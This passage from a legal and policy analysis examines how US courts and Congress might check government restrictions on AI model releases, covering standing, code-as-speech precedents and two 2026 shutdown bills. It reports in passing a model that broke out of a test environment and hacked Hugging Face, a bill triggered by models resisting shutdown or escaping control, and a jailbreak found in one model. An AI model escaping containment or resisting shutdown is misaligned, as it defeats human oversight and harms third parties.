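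Those outsiders face the problem of standing, which decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users sued Biden administration officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to throw out the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that comes from the defendant's conduct and that a court order could remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show a substantial risk of future harm. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not tie the removals they complained of to particular officials.

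A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June had better evidence than the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI had said publicly that the government asked for the limit. But the restriction soon ended, so the customer would have to show that another model they wanted would probably be restricted too. The users in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear what others would have posted. The Court has accepted such claims only from listeners with a specific connection to the speaker. A paying customer might qualify, but a member of the public probably would not.

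The Administrative Procedure Act does little to protect companies from informal pressure, such as a telephone call from an official. It generally lets courts review only final agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. An official who asks a company for a month's delay has not made a decision or imposed a duty. Export decisions are also mostly exempt from the act.

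A company can still ask a judge to stop a constitutional violation without relying on that act, but it would struggle to get damages for a past violation. A federal statute lets people sue state officials such as Vullo for damages, but no equivalent covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for First Amendment retaliation. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court granted Vullo immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

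### Whether releasing a model is speech

The best precedents for developers come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a potential weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licensing rules for such code as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

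The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

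A developer could argue that weights are like Bernstein's program. Researchers publish them so that others can study and improve a model, and a rule against publishing without approval is a prior restraint. Developers also make many choices about what a model will say, much as an editor does. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the government may require advance approval only if it decides quickly, bears the burden of proof and allows prompt court review. If the June framework worked as a licence in practice, it would have trouble meeting those conditions, because officials have no published deadline and developers have no right of appeal.

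The government's reply is that a model is a tool. Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. In that respect weights are more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is protected speech. Courts also allow more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. The government could defend a restriction on a model that can break into hospital networks in the same way.

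That reply seems strong when a model has dangerous hacking capabilities and the company doesn't give customers its weights. It is weaker when a company publishes the weights with a research paper, and weaker still when officials object to opinions in the model's output. Even when restricting a tool, the government would normally have to show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is no broader than that interest requires.

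Courts have so far said little about AI itself, mostly in cases about other subjects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that let AI decide which posts were hateful would still be making a human, expressive choice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's replies as speech at an early stage of a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. People who use AI to express themselves have done better. In 2024 a judge in California blocked most of a state law on election deepfakes in a suit by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The court that ruled against the Pentagon's ban protected Anthropic's public criticism, so it did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are speech.

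### Conditions on contracts and broad readings of old laws

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one they aren't entitled to. In a 2013 case brought by the Alliance for Open Society International, the Supreme Court held that Congress could decide how its AIDS funding was spent but could not require recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By that reasoning, an agency may buy a chatbot that meets its own standard of neutrality but may not require the developer to change the version it sells to others. That boundary could become harder to see as conditions spread. The Energy Department's clause on the "woke AI" principles applies to subcontractors at every tier, according to Tillipman. She also warned that a company challenging a procurement decision could contest the terms it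 can see, but perhaps not a classified benchmark behind them. The doctrine would do little for a supplier that had only agreed to a security test, because it protects constitutional rights and not every commercial freedom.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. A developer could use it to challenge a chatbot licence requirement based on export law, or a permanent reporting duty based on the Defense Production Act. The doctrine's reach is uncertain, since only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it in the 2026 tariff case, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it does not normally apply to national security or foreign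 affairs. It has almost no effect on informal requests, because an official who only asks does not claim statutory power.

### Two bills that would let the government stop a model

Congress could pass a new statute to replace the arguments about old ones. On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills. The broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the technical means to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

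| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took over $100 million of computing power to develop |
| What must come first | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or escaping control |
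| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time if the secretary makes new findings | No limit in the text |
| First appeal | A hearing in the department, with a decision within 30 days | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
| Court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
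| Highest civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
| Effect on other federal powers | Replaces them where the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk | None |

The FRONTIER Act would also require the kind of auditing that companies left vague in the Accord. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, give it unredacted records, and publish a version of each report. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to register their owners, addresses and contacts, but they would not need a licence for their models or have to prove at registration that a model is safe.

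Section 8(l) of the proposal matters most for a president. It would make section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A president who ignored this would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest.

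The restrictions of June 2026 show how much room the clause leaves the executive branch. Lutnick based the Fable letter on military intelligence and emerging technology, so he could argue that the clause did not cover the letter. Anthropic would answer that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for it. The clause covers even an informal request that has the "effect" of limiting a release, but calling a request unenforceable changes little, and only the developer can sue. OpenAI would have had a better case in June, but it would have had the same reasons not to sue.

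Court review would also be slower than the timetable suggests. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before an ordinary appeal began. A final order could keep a model unavailable for about 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. If releasing a model is speech, a judge might doubt that this timetable is fast enough. Still, Anthropic would have had more than it got in June: reasons, conditions for lifting the order, access to the evidence, and a hearing at which the government had to justify its action. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

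The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Fable case, in which Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak but no model escaped anyone's control. It may not even cover the incident that prompted it, in which one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran could argue that this was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and this environment was no longer controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply.

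In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by his office, Representative Ted Lieu says he wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the Trump administration would decide when to use that authority. The objection is fair for a bill with no time limit on orders. But the administration showed in June that it could take a model offline with fewer procedures than either bill requires, so someone who distrusts the president would gain more from the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause than from having no law.

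Neither bill requires the government to test every powerful model before release. A 2025 bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require such testing through the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three sponsors from each party and was pending in two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models.

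Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, is now rewriting it. Her version would leave stronger state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had published a summary on 19 November but no full text. Until the text is published, outsiders cannot be sure that it will keep the limits on the president as they were in the July version.

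Both July bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What the new majorities can demand

Over the summer, members of Congress asked the administration for information they could not compel it to provide. In early August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked it to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They wanted a reply within 30 days, MeriTalk reported. In the letter, published as Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they argued that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". Jim Banks, a Republican senator, also sent the Treasury questions about unreleased models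 that week, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the June order's framework, without success.

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Trump could claim executive privilege over the framework, and such disputes are slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. A committee might have more success subpoenaing the companies that commented on a draft, since they have no executive privilege of their own, although the government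 could object that the text is classified.

Democrats have not agreed on who should lead this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers, Lau and colleagues reported. A new bipartisan caucus also plans to help write bills and look into AI incidents as they happen.

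Passing a law is harder than demanding documents. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to reach a final vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Center for American Progress proposes letting Congress override any restriction on a model, but under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can undo such an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

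Democrats have a better chance with bills that Trump needs. They could use a spending bill to limit secret restrictions, for example by denying money to enforce any restriction that the Commerce Department has not explained to Congress. Trump would have to accept the limit or veto the whole bill. If the current Congress extends the Defense Production Act for only a few months, Democrats could also make the limit a condition of the next renewal.
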